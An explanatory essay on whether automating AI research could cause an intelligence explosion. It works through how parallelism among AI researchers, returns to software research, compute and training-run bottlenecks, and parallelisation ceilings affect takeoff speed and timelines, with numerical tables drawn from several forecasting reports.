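Noam Brown of OpenAI gives a forecast for research itself. He doesn't expect agent teams to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times. Turning the power law round shows how much more labour each of these speed-ups would take:

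| Exponent | Labour for 3 times the pace | Labour for 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 times | 4.6 million times |
| 0.6 | 6 times | 2,200 times |
| 1.4 | 2.2 times | 27 times |

Brown's forecast fits well with an exponent of 0.3. It is hard to reconcile with an exponent of 1.4, because a laboratory would then need only 27 times its present research labour to work 100 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.6, whether the forecast is plausible depends on how soon laboratories have thousands of times their present research labour, and on whether chips keep pace with that growth.

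The tests that compare teams of different sizes stop at about a hundred agents, while the models need exponents for workforces of millions. Suppose the exponent λ is 0.6 for the first hundredfold increase in labour. If it stays at 0.6, a 10,000-fold increase makes research 250 times as fast. If it falls to 0.3 beyond the first hundredfold, research is 63 times as fast, and if it falls to zero, 16 times. Even perfect measurements on teams of up to a hundred agents would be the same in all three cases. They couldn't support Naam's extension to a billion agents either, since that is ten million times the size of the largest team in those tests.

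## How does the degree of parallelism affect whether an intelligence explosion happens?

Forecasters usually judge the chance of an intelligence explosion from past progress in software, and when they do, the degree of parallelism (λ) can drop out of the calculation. In that case, a low λ, which means that AI researchers get in each other's way, makes an explosion smaller and slower but doesn't prevent it.

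### More researchers against harder problems

In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with an imaginary laboratory in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

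If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and if the third takes 4.5 papers, four researchers need just over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the last. If this pattern continued, software would become infinitely good after eight months, but physical limits would stop it well before then.

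Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time the number of researchers doubles.

This example assumes that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, two researchers write only 1.41 papers a month, so three papers take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and the explosion fizzles out. If we knew how many papers each doubling took, λ would determine whether an explosion happens. In practice, forecasters have to infer that number from past progress, and their estimate depends on λ.

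### The growth equation

Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A, the level of software efficiency, gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is research labour, c is a constant, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent, because 2^(−0.4) is 0.76.

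While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the number of researchers those chips can run, so L = k × A, where k is another constant. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × (k × A)^λ × A^(−β) = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If λ equals β, A grows at a constant percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, or

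r = λ/β > 1

This r is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is about 1.7 in the laboratory that has an intelligence explosion and 0.6 in the one that does not.

### Why λ can drop out

Nobody can observe β directly, but we can observe how fast software improved while the number of human researchers grew. If the growth rate of A stayed constant, then L^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant too, so L^λ and A^β grew equally fast. In terms of growth rates,

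λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

The right-hand side doesn't contain λ. This is why Eth and Davidson can estimate r from two doubling times without knowing λ.

The imaginary laboratory shows why. Suppose that before AI took over, human researchers doubled software efficiency every year while their number grew by 50 per cent a year. If λ was 1, they wrote 50 per cent more papers each year, so each doubling must have taken 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If λ was 0.5, they wrote only 22 per cent more, so each doubling took 1.22 times as many.

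If AI takes over the research, the number of researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers write 1.41 times as many papers in the same time, but the next doubling of efficiency requires only 1.22 times as many papers as the last, so it takes 0.87 times as long. At λ = 1, it takes 0.75 times as long. Progress accelerates in both cases. A lower λ makes the extra AI researchers less useful, but it also means that ideas were getting harder to find at a slower rate than a higher λ would imply.

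Davidson and Houlden use this reasoning to defend drawing r and the exponent on labour independently in their simulations. Their best evidence is about r, so a high exponent on labour would imply a high β.

To rule out an explosion, a sceptic therefore has to show that AI researchers would lose more from working in parallel than people did, not just that they duplicate work or wait for each other.

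### What λ still changes

Even with r fixed, λ affects both the first jump, when AI suddenly provides far more research labour than people did, and the acceleration that follows. The table assumes that r is 1.5:

| λ | Implied β | First jump from 100 times the labour | Effect of a tenfold rise in A on the growth rate | Doublings of A before the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 4 times as fast | × 1.26 | 10 |
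| 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 times | × 1.47 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 25 times | × 1.71 | 4.3 |

At λ = 0.3, for example, β is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.1, so each tenfold increase in A multiplies it by 1.26. Once software is a thousand times as efficient, progress is 8 times as fast as it was under human researchers if λ is 0.3, and 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7. Both cases meet the condition for an explosion, but people living through them would be unlikely to call both explosions.

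A low λ also makes a fizzle more gradual. In an example from Forethought's report that leaves out the stepping-on-toes effect, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes 30 days, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With λ at 0.3 and the same r and first doubling, the next four would take about 33, 36, 39 and 43 days.

A fizzle can still bring a great deal of progress. If AI provides 100 times the labour and r is 0.7, software improves about 46,000-fold before progress slows to its old human pace. If efficiency used to double every six months, that improvement would have taken nearly eight years at the old pace. λ doesn't affect the size of this improvement either, because a lower λ reduces the initial speed-up and the later slowdown in the same proportion. It only affects how long the improvement takes.

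### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates of r from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, where the 90 per cent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare efficiency growth of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of 4, but they put little trust in this estimate.

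They then raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out many gains in ability, and lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because their scenario has a fixed amount of hardware. Davidson and Houlden show their own adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
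| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates after the first jump. The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments happen to cancel. Several of these adjustments are largely guesses, so an r of 1.2 is only weak evidence for an explosion.

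An r of 1.2 would also produce only a mild intelligence explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If that limit were 60 doublings away, r would fall below 1 after ten. By then, progress would have sped up by only about a fifth if λ, the exponent on labour, were 0.3, or by a little under half if it were 0.6. Their median estimate for the first jump in the pace of progress is eightfold. Under these assumptions, most of the increase in pace comes from that jump, which depends heavily on λ, and very little comes from the feedback loop.

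The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an explosion. As Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they argued in November 2026 that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

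If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an explosion requires only that β is below λ. Bloom and his co-authors found ideas getting harder to find in every area they studied, including computer chips. But according to Eth and Davidson, Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though both figures may be too high. Chip progress didn't explode, because people were doing the research and better chips didn't automatically produce more researchers.

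Progress can also require increasing research effort when r is above 1. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to an index of AI ability, and r is 1.5. Research effort then has to double for every 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so each gain of that size takes twice as much effort as the one before. To use this increase as an argument against an explosion, Garicano and Imas need to show that the required effort rises faster than AI can add research labour. Smith doesn't report their value for r.

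Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also finds that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. This rough calculation describes current conditions, while r > 1 is the condition for fully automated research. As long as people do much of the work, a 1 per cent improvement in software adds less than 1 per cent to research labour. If it adds e per cent, acceleration requires e × λ > β, so e must exceed 1/r, or about 0.67 when r = 1.5. The feedback loops could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration today but strong enough after full automation.

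Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI would cause an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, which is much more pessimistic than Davidson and Houlden's estimate. Estimates of r rely on short records and uncertain adjustments, so neither view can be ruled out.

### When past progress is a poor guide

Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. For example, the argument that λ drops out requires steady past growth, no dependence on growing computing power, and a λ that stays the same after automation.

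If past growth wasn't steady, the estimate of r depends on λ. Suppose research labour grew at 50 per cent a year and software efficiency at 75 per cent. If those rates were steady, r is 1.5. If the growth rate of efficiency was itself rising by 5 per cent a year, r is 2.25 at λ = 0.3 and 1.75 at λ = 0.7. If it was falling by 5 per cent a year, r is about 1.1 at λ = 0.3 and 1.3 at λ = 0.7. The estimate of r will be too high if AI already does part of the research but the analyst counts only human researchers, because this attributes AI's work to them.

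Growth in computing power is a bigger problem, because researchers had more and more chips for experiments over the period these estimates cover. If labour and chips matter equally and grew at the same rate, half of the growth in research input came from chips. With fixed hardware, that half disappears, so an apparent r of 1.5 falls to 0.75. If chips grew twice as fast as labour, r falls to 0.5. This correction depends on the relative importance of labour and chips, but still not on λ.

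The true reduction may be smaller, because experiments need less computing power as software becomes more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. If the computing power needed per experiment fell in proportion to efficiency gains, the figure would return to the full 1.5 if chips and labour grew equally fast. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden add that the number of experiments at the largest scale hasn't really grown, because each new generation of models takes more chips to train.

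They therefore reduced r only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of growth in chips. If they had halved it and made the remaining adjustments in the same way, they would have ended at about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and their central estimate would have implied a fizzle rather than acceleration.

Finally, λ may be lower for a huge AI workforce than it was for people. Past growth tells us the ratio of the old λ to β, but the new λ determines what happens after automation:

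new r = old r × (new λ / old λ)

Suppose the old r was 1.5 and the old λ was 0.6, so β is 0.4. If λ falls to 0.3 once there are millions of AI researchers, r falls to 0.75 and progress slows. With an old r of 1.5, an explosion can still happen if λ falls by up to a third. The limit is a sixth if the old r was 1.2, and two thirds if it was 3.

Experiments on agent teams are therefore most useful when they allow a comparison with people. A λ of 0.4 for AI would make an explosion less likely if human researchers had managed 0.7, but more likely if they had managed 0.3. If agents and people have similar values of λ, as Ord thinks, r would stay roughly unchanged. If returns diminish faster than any power law, as Naam claims, λ keeps falling as the workforce grows and eventually drops below β, however high r was at the start.

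### More copies, or faster and cleverer ones

So far, better software has only increased the number of researchers. It could also make each of them think faster or better, and λ doesn't limit those gains in the same way. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation of the first jump,

effective research labour = thinking speed × (number of copies)^λ

At λ = 0.3, doubling the number of copies increases effective labour by 23 per cent, while doubling their thinking speed increases it by 100 per cent. A faster researcher can take the same steps in the same order in less time, with no extra colleagues to consult.

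If software improvements went entirely into speed, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1−β) instead of A^(λ−β). The table again uses a historical r of 1.5, and shows how much a tenfold rise in A would multiply the growth rate:

| λ | Implied β | All gains go into more copies | All gains go into faster copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.26 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.47 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.71 | 3.4 |

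A low λ weakens an intelligence explosion that relies on running more copies of AI researchers, but strengthens one that relies on running them faster. If human researchers made steady progress even though working in parallel made each of them much less productive, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have been rising fairly slowly. Faster AI researchers would benefit from that slow rise without the penalty for working in parallel.

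The speed column is an upper limit, because thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. If chips matter as much as labour, the 6.3 in the top row falls to 2.5. A laboratory also couldn't put every gain into speed. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, might bring 1,000 times as many copies that think only four times as fast but are also significantly more capable. λ still makes a large difference with this mixture. Without counting the gain in ability, effective labour would rise about 32-fold at λ = 0.3 and 500-fold at λ = 0.7.

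Gains in ability are harder to put into the equation. Davidson and Houlden count them as extra copies, but the number of copies that equals a given gain depends on λ. If a cleverer model made research 1.5 times as fast, a laboratory would need 1.8 times as many copies of the old model to match it at λ = 0.7, and 3.9 times as many at λ = 0.3.

This matters for r because one of the largest adjustments in Davidson and Houlden's estimate, from 1.4 to 2.8, relies on converting gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies. They estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in copies based on machine-learning experiments, or 2.5 based on productivity studies. If we know how much a cleverer model speeds up research, a lower λ means that more copies are needed to match that speed-up, which raises r. When they leave out gains in ability and count only how many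 copies the chips can run, their estimate of r before any adjustment for fixed hardware is between 1 and 2 instead of about 4.

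## Is there a limit to how many researchers can be used at once?

There is almost certainly a limit, but nobody knows whether it is ten times today's research workforce or a billion times. The standard growth equation uses a power law, which has no such limit. In the model, a laboratory can reach any speed by adding enough researchers, as long as λ is above zero.

Trammell uses the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity to explain why this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds that each build on the last.

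The power law implies that a large enough group of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose 100 engineers would need two years. To finish in ten minutes, they would have to work about 105,000 times as fast. At λ = 0.7, that takes 15 million times as many engineers, or 1.5 billion, which is about the population of India.

An AI laboratory also can't avoid the problem by testing every possible version of a model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a storage device that held them all.

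### A ceiling that rises as technology improves

In Trammell's model, better tools raise the limit on how many researchers a project can use. An accurate simulator of the robot factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams are his example from AI. Cursor's redesign of its coding teams, which greatly reduced clashes between agents, seems to be another.

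The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together:

useful research labour = the smaller of (available research labour, parallelisation ceiling)

The parallelisation ceiling is the most research labour a field can use productively at once with its current tools. If the ceiling is 20,000 researchers, adding another thousand beyond that contributes nothing until the tools improve.

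Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the bigger constraint. If he is right, we can't learn much from past data about the limit on how many researchers can be used at once, because people seldom reached it. An automated laboratory could reach it very quickly.

He distinguishes three cases, which depend on how fast the ceiling rises. To put numbers on them, we can add a ceiling to the growth equation and set λ at 0.6 and r at 1.5. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, but it takes 1.59 times as many useful ones just to keep progress at the same pace. The table assumes that the laboratory starts exactly at the ceiling and that the first doubling takes 30 days:

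| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Time for 11th doubling | Time for 21st doubling | Researchers with useful work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 days | 1.9 days | all |
| 1.74 times | 17 days | 10 days | 1 in 16 |
| 1.59 times | 30 days | 30 days | 1 in 100 |
| 1.41 times | 60 days | 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

In Trammell's first case, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, and the usual result holds. In the second, parallelisation technology improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, which here means that it rises by a factor of between 1.59 and 2 per doubling. An explosion still happens, but more slowly, and most of the AI researchers end up with nothing useful to do.

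In the third case, the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. The last row of the table goes beyond his three cases and shows that if the ceiling rises more slowly still, progress slows even though r is 1.5.

An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for this kind of explosion, but no longer enough. A forecaster also needs to know how much research it takes to raise the ceiling, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this. His proposed NanoGPT experiment could help if it recorded the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

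The cut-off in this model is probably too sharp. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which credits the idea to Trammell, describes a more gradual version. A growing population of AI researchers would do the most parallelisable tasks first, so each new group would find work that is harder to divide. λ would then fall steadily instead of dropping to zero at a certain size. A gradual decline is harder to detect, because λ might hardly change over the range of team sizes that an experimenter can test.

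### When the ceiling would start to matter

If AI copies are much easier to coordinate than people, as Trammell thinks they may be, the switch to AI could bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 human researchers, its methods could absorb 20,000, and AI then gives it the equivalent of two million. With λ at 0.6, progress would become 63 times as fast if there were no ceiling, but only 4 times as fast with the old one. If the switch to AI also raised the ceiling fiftyfold, to a million, progress would become 42 times as fast with the same λ.

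Trammell points out that the ceiling can make a large jump and still be finite, so a workforce that keeps growing fast enough may eventually catch up. But this could take a long time. Suppose that after the switch to AI the ceiling is 100 times the number of researchers available, and that it then grows by a factor of only 1.59 each time software efficiency doubles, as in the third case. The workforce would need 20 doublings to catch up. By then software would be a million times as efficient, and progress would be 16 times as fast as at the start.

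Software might also approach its computational and physical limits before the number of researchers reaches its ceiling, in which case the ceiling would never matter. Chan and colleagues expect those limits to push r below 1 eventually. The factory example doesn't help much here, because it shows that a ceiling exists but not how high it is.

Better communication could remove much of the coordination problem. If future systems could exchange their internal representations directly, as Davidson and Houlden suggested, and could remember and learn from everything the others did, a million of them might divide up work with little waste. This would address only one of the two causes of the limit, because experiments would still take time.

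Another objection is that the ceiling limits only the benefit of having more researchers, while AI can also speed up research by becoming more intelligent. Trammell accepts this and notes that AI systems might develop better judgement about research much faster than people can. A further objection is that the ceiling doesn't apply to manufacturing, so robots that build more robots could cause explosive economic growth even if research had stopped accelerating. However, building factories takes longer than copying software.

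So the model gives no strong reason to expect a fizzle, and Trammell doesn't claim that it does. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts that infer the explosion, and especially its timing, from past growth alone.

### Training runs and generation time

Some parts of research are hard to shorten. A training run, for example, consists of many small updates that have to happen in order. A run of a million updates at five seconds each lasts 58 days. Extra chips can share the work within each update, but past a certain point only faster chips or better algorithms make the run faster.

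Work in the physical world can be slower still. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks how we could tell when a crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, could produce AI with general human abilities. Such a programme uses enormous resources to save time, which works best when researchers can try several approaches at once and quickly see which ones succeed. If one part needs lengthy training in the physical world, it limits the speed of the whole project, whatever the budget.

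Ord makes delays of this kind central to his theory in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Generation time is how long the feedback loop takes to get from a better AI to the next AI it helps to build, and it depends on what the AI is improving. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, designing a better way to train models takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds.

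The usual equations ignore these delays and treat progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. If r stays above 1, software in these equations passes every finite level before a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. The asymptote is 232 days after the start in the first row of the table above, and 556 days after the start in the second. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI will really become infinitely capable. People in the field expect the equations to stop working before that date, perhaps after enormous progress.

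If the generation time is fixed, even the equations can't produce an asymptote, because only a limited number of turns fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each turn takes three months, and software improves 2-fold in the first turn, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third and so on. The software would be 1,024 times as good after one year and about 69 billion times as good after two. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it stays finite at every date.

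For an asymptote, the turns must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers make chips faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

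Turns that keep getting shorter may not be enough to produce an asymptote. If they took 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, a thousand turns would take 15 years and a million would take 29 years, and the total would grow without limit. The size of the improvement in each turn matters much less. Ord proves that even small and shrinking improvements produce an asymptote if the turns shorten fast enough and the improvements add up without limit.

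Generation time also limits what a large workforce can achieve. More researchers can make each generation more productive by testing more ideas before the laboratory trains its next model, but they can't make a generation shorter than its critical path. Even with perfect division of labour (a λ of 1), adding researchers produces no asymptote unless something else keeps shortening the generations.

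Observers would struggle to tell from the growth rate which kind of explosion was under way. Suppose a measure of intelligence rises by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. Ord shows that this pattern could continue for ever without an asymptote, although in the standard equations accelerating growth like this always leads to one. The measure would still grow about 310-fold in the first year. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

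Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

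Progress would still be extremely fast if the shortest possible turn were a week. Software that doubled in efficiency with each turn would double 52 times in a year, and would probably reach its physical limits within the year. An explosion could therefore be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

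### Could training runs keep getting shorter?

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report treats long training runs as one of two major obstacles to an explosion on fixed hardware. The first stage of training the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for months. If each generation of AI can build only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, progress could be much slower than the basic equations suggest.

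Eth and Davidson think long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Researchers can make some improvements without training a new model, by writing better instructions for an existing one, improving the software around it or giving it a short period of extra training. If long runs held up everything else, laboratories would also have a strong reason to look for more such methods.

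Laboratories could also make the runs shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model in the same two months. Or it could make the run three times as short and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If it could repeat this after every run, the two choices would look like this:

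| | Always two months | Three times as short each time |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 60 days | 60 days |
| Second run | 60 days | 20 days |
| Third run | 60 days | 7 days |
| Fourth run | 60 days | 2 days |
| Total training time | 240 days | 89 days |
| Effective training of the fourth model, relative to the first | 27,000 times | 1,000 times |

The length of a training run is partly the laboratory's choice. It weighs the advantage of finishing early against the price of chips and the chance that they will soon get cheaper. During an intelligence explosion, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so Eth and Davidson expect laboratories to choose much shorter runs.

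The weak point is the supply of efficiency gains. At the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years, with efficiency doubling about every six months, a 30-fold gain takes nearly two and a half years. In the example, the laboratory needs another 30-fold gain after every run, including the one that lasts a week. Any gain used to shorten runs also can't be used to train better models, which are needed to find the next gain. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that keeping r above 1 might not allow for ever shorter runs, and that the methods without long training runs may not be enough to sustain progress.

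They also write that runs could eventually approach zero duration as long as each can be somewhat shorter than the last. Ord shows mathematically that an asymptote requires the runs to shrink fast enough, and he expects them to reach a minimum length. In practice, the difference may be small. If run lengths followed the pattern 60, 30, 20 and 15 days, which shrinks too slowly for an asymptote, a laboratory could still complete 100 runs in 311 days.

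### Sharing a fixed number of chips

Computing power limits how many experiments can run at once. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and enough computing power for 100 simultaneous experiments has one experiment for every 10,000 researchers. How much the researchers without an experiment to run can contribute depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives arguments on both sides. More labour could reduce the need for experiments, because researchers could choose them more carefully, design them better and try ideas on a small scale first. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas, which may take a lot of computing power.

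Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research input rises when labour increases but the number of chips doesn't, in a standard formula that gives the two equal weight:

| How well labour replaces chips | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2 times | 2 times |
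| As Davidson and Houlden assume (σ = 1) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 30 times | 2,550 times |

With a fixed number of chips, research has a hard ceiling if σ is below 1, even if the researchers coordinate perfectly. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1. Whitfill, an economist who co-wrote the paper on compute bottlenecks, points out in an online discussion that σ may also change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out. Nobody could predict this from early measurements, since labour would have been replacing chips quite well until then.

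Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find many ways to save computing power. The researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the important results are in. They could also analyse each result more thoroughly and compare it with every earlier one. If this weren't enough, the field might move towards methods that need fewer large experiments, or even towards AI that researchers design explicitly instead of training.

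Some of these savings can happen only once. Suppose that out of every 100 experiments, 30 fail because of bugs, 50 test ideas that a more careful researcher would have rejected, and 20 are useful. Perfect planning would make the same chips five times as productive. After that, further progress would depend on reducing the compute each useful experiment needs.

More efficient software could reduce the computing power needed for experiments. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that this requirement may not fall much as software improves elsewhere. For instance, an idea that works only in very large AI models has to be tested on very large AI models. If the requirement doesn't fall much, simple models of AI progress that count only researchers' labour overstate the case for an intelligence explosion.

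Eth and Davidson's range for r on fixed hardware allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. They think an explosion is at least decently likely, but say we can't be confident either way. They add that hardware probably won't stay fixed, which would make an explosion more likely. New chips take time to design and manufacture, though, so they would contribute less to an explosion that lasted only a few months.

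### While people still do part of the work

Before AI can do all research tasks, the tasks left to people impose another ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that a laboratory can produce in this situation, even with unlimited computing power:

maximum research = human research labour × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and σ is 0, meaning every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, because people can spend all their time on the remaining tenth of the tasks and do ten times as much work on them. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times. If AI can do 99 per cent of tasks,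 the two ceilings rise to 100 and 10,000 times.

More copies of the same AI can't raise this ceiling. It rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks, so a laboratory needs AI that is more capable as well as cheaper to run. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

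AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about which constraint would matter most. One expected that human time, now a key constraint, would no longer be one after AI passed a certain threshold of ability. Another saw no definite limit except perhaps data. Two thought that AI would easily produce many ideas but would find it harder to tell good ones from bad. Millions of AI researchers could generate ideas in parallel, but if they needed experiments to choose between them, they would still have to wait for chips to run those experiments.

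## What does the degree of parallelism imply for timelines?

Suppose an AI laboratory automates its research and its research labour rises a hundredfold overnight. Leave aside any ceiling on how many researchers it can use, and any acceleration that follows. The new pace then depends on λ and on whether the laboratory can also run more experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and the number of experiments stays the same, the exponent on labour is λ/2 instead of λ:

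| λ | Pace if experiments grow with labour | Time for a year's progress | Pace if experiments don't grow | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 58 days | 2.5 times | 145 days |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 23 days | 4.0 times | 92 days |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 9 days | 6.3 times | 58 days |

In the middle row, for example, 100^0.6 is about 16, and 365 days divided by 16 is 23.

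The assumption about experiments usually affects the answer most. If research is running at 16 times the old pace, changing λ by 0.2 makes it 2.5 times faster or slower, while holding experiments fixed makes it four times slower. Only moving λ across its whole range, from 0.4 to 0.8, makes a bigger difference. That difference is 6.3-fold, and it shrinks to 2.5-fold when experiments are held fixed.

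For the first months after automation, the fixed case is probably more accurate, because a laboratory can copy its agents in a day but can't get a hundred times as many chips that quickly. If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, the outcome will fall between the two cases.

The speedup also depends on how much of the hundredfold increase in labour comes from more copies and how much from faster thinking. If λ is 0.6 and experiments are fixed, a hundred copies at normal speed make research four times as fast. Ten copies that each think ten times as fast provide the same amount of labour but make research 6.3 times as fast, because λ reduces only the gain from adding copies.

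All these figures describe progress in software. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If software improves four times as fast but there are no new chips, each year therefore brings two years of overall AI progress rather than four.

### The date of automation and the speed afterwards

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive combines a guess about when AI will take over AI research with a guess about how fast research will go after that. Suppose AI takes over at the start of 2028, when some further goal is still five years away at the old pace. With experiments fixed, the laboratory reaches the goal at the end of 2029 if λ is 0.4, in April 2029 if λ is 0.6 and in October 2028 if λ is 0.8.

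A two-year delay in AI taking over would move all three dates by two years, more than the 14 months between the first and the last. λ matters more for distant goals. A goal 20 years away at the old pace would take eight, five or three years, depending on λ.

Parallelism has much less effect on when AI takes over research than on takeoff speed. AI takes over when a model can do every part of the research, including judging which experiments are worth running, and extra copies rarely supply a skill that the model lacks. The degree of parallelism, λ, still has some influence because agents already help with the work. Suppose agents have quadrupled a laboratory's research labour, roughly as OpenAI's count of agent hours suggests, and full automation would take four years at the pace before agents. With experiments held fixed, it would instead take 3.2 years if λ is 0.3 and 2.5 years if λ is 0.7.

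Forecasters don't need λ to estimate the current pace, because they can try to measure it directly. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which The Indian Express reports as 1.9 times the earlier rate, already includes whatever the agents gain or lose by working in parallel. Nobody can measure the pace of a fully automated laboratory yet, so forecasts of it have to rely on something like λ.

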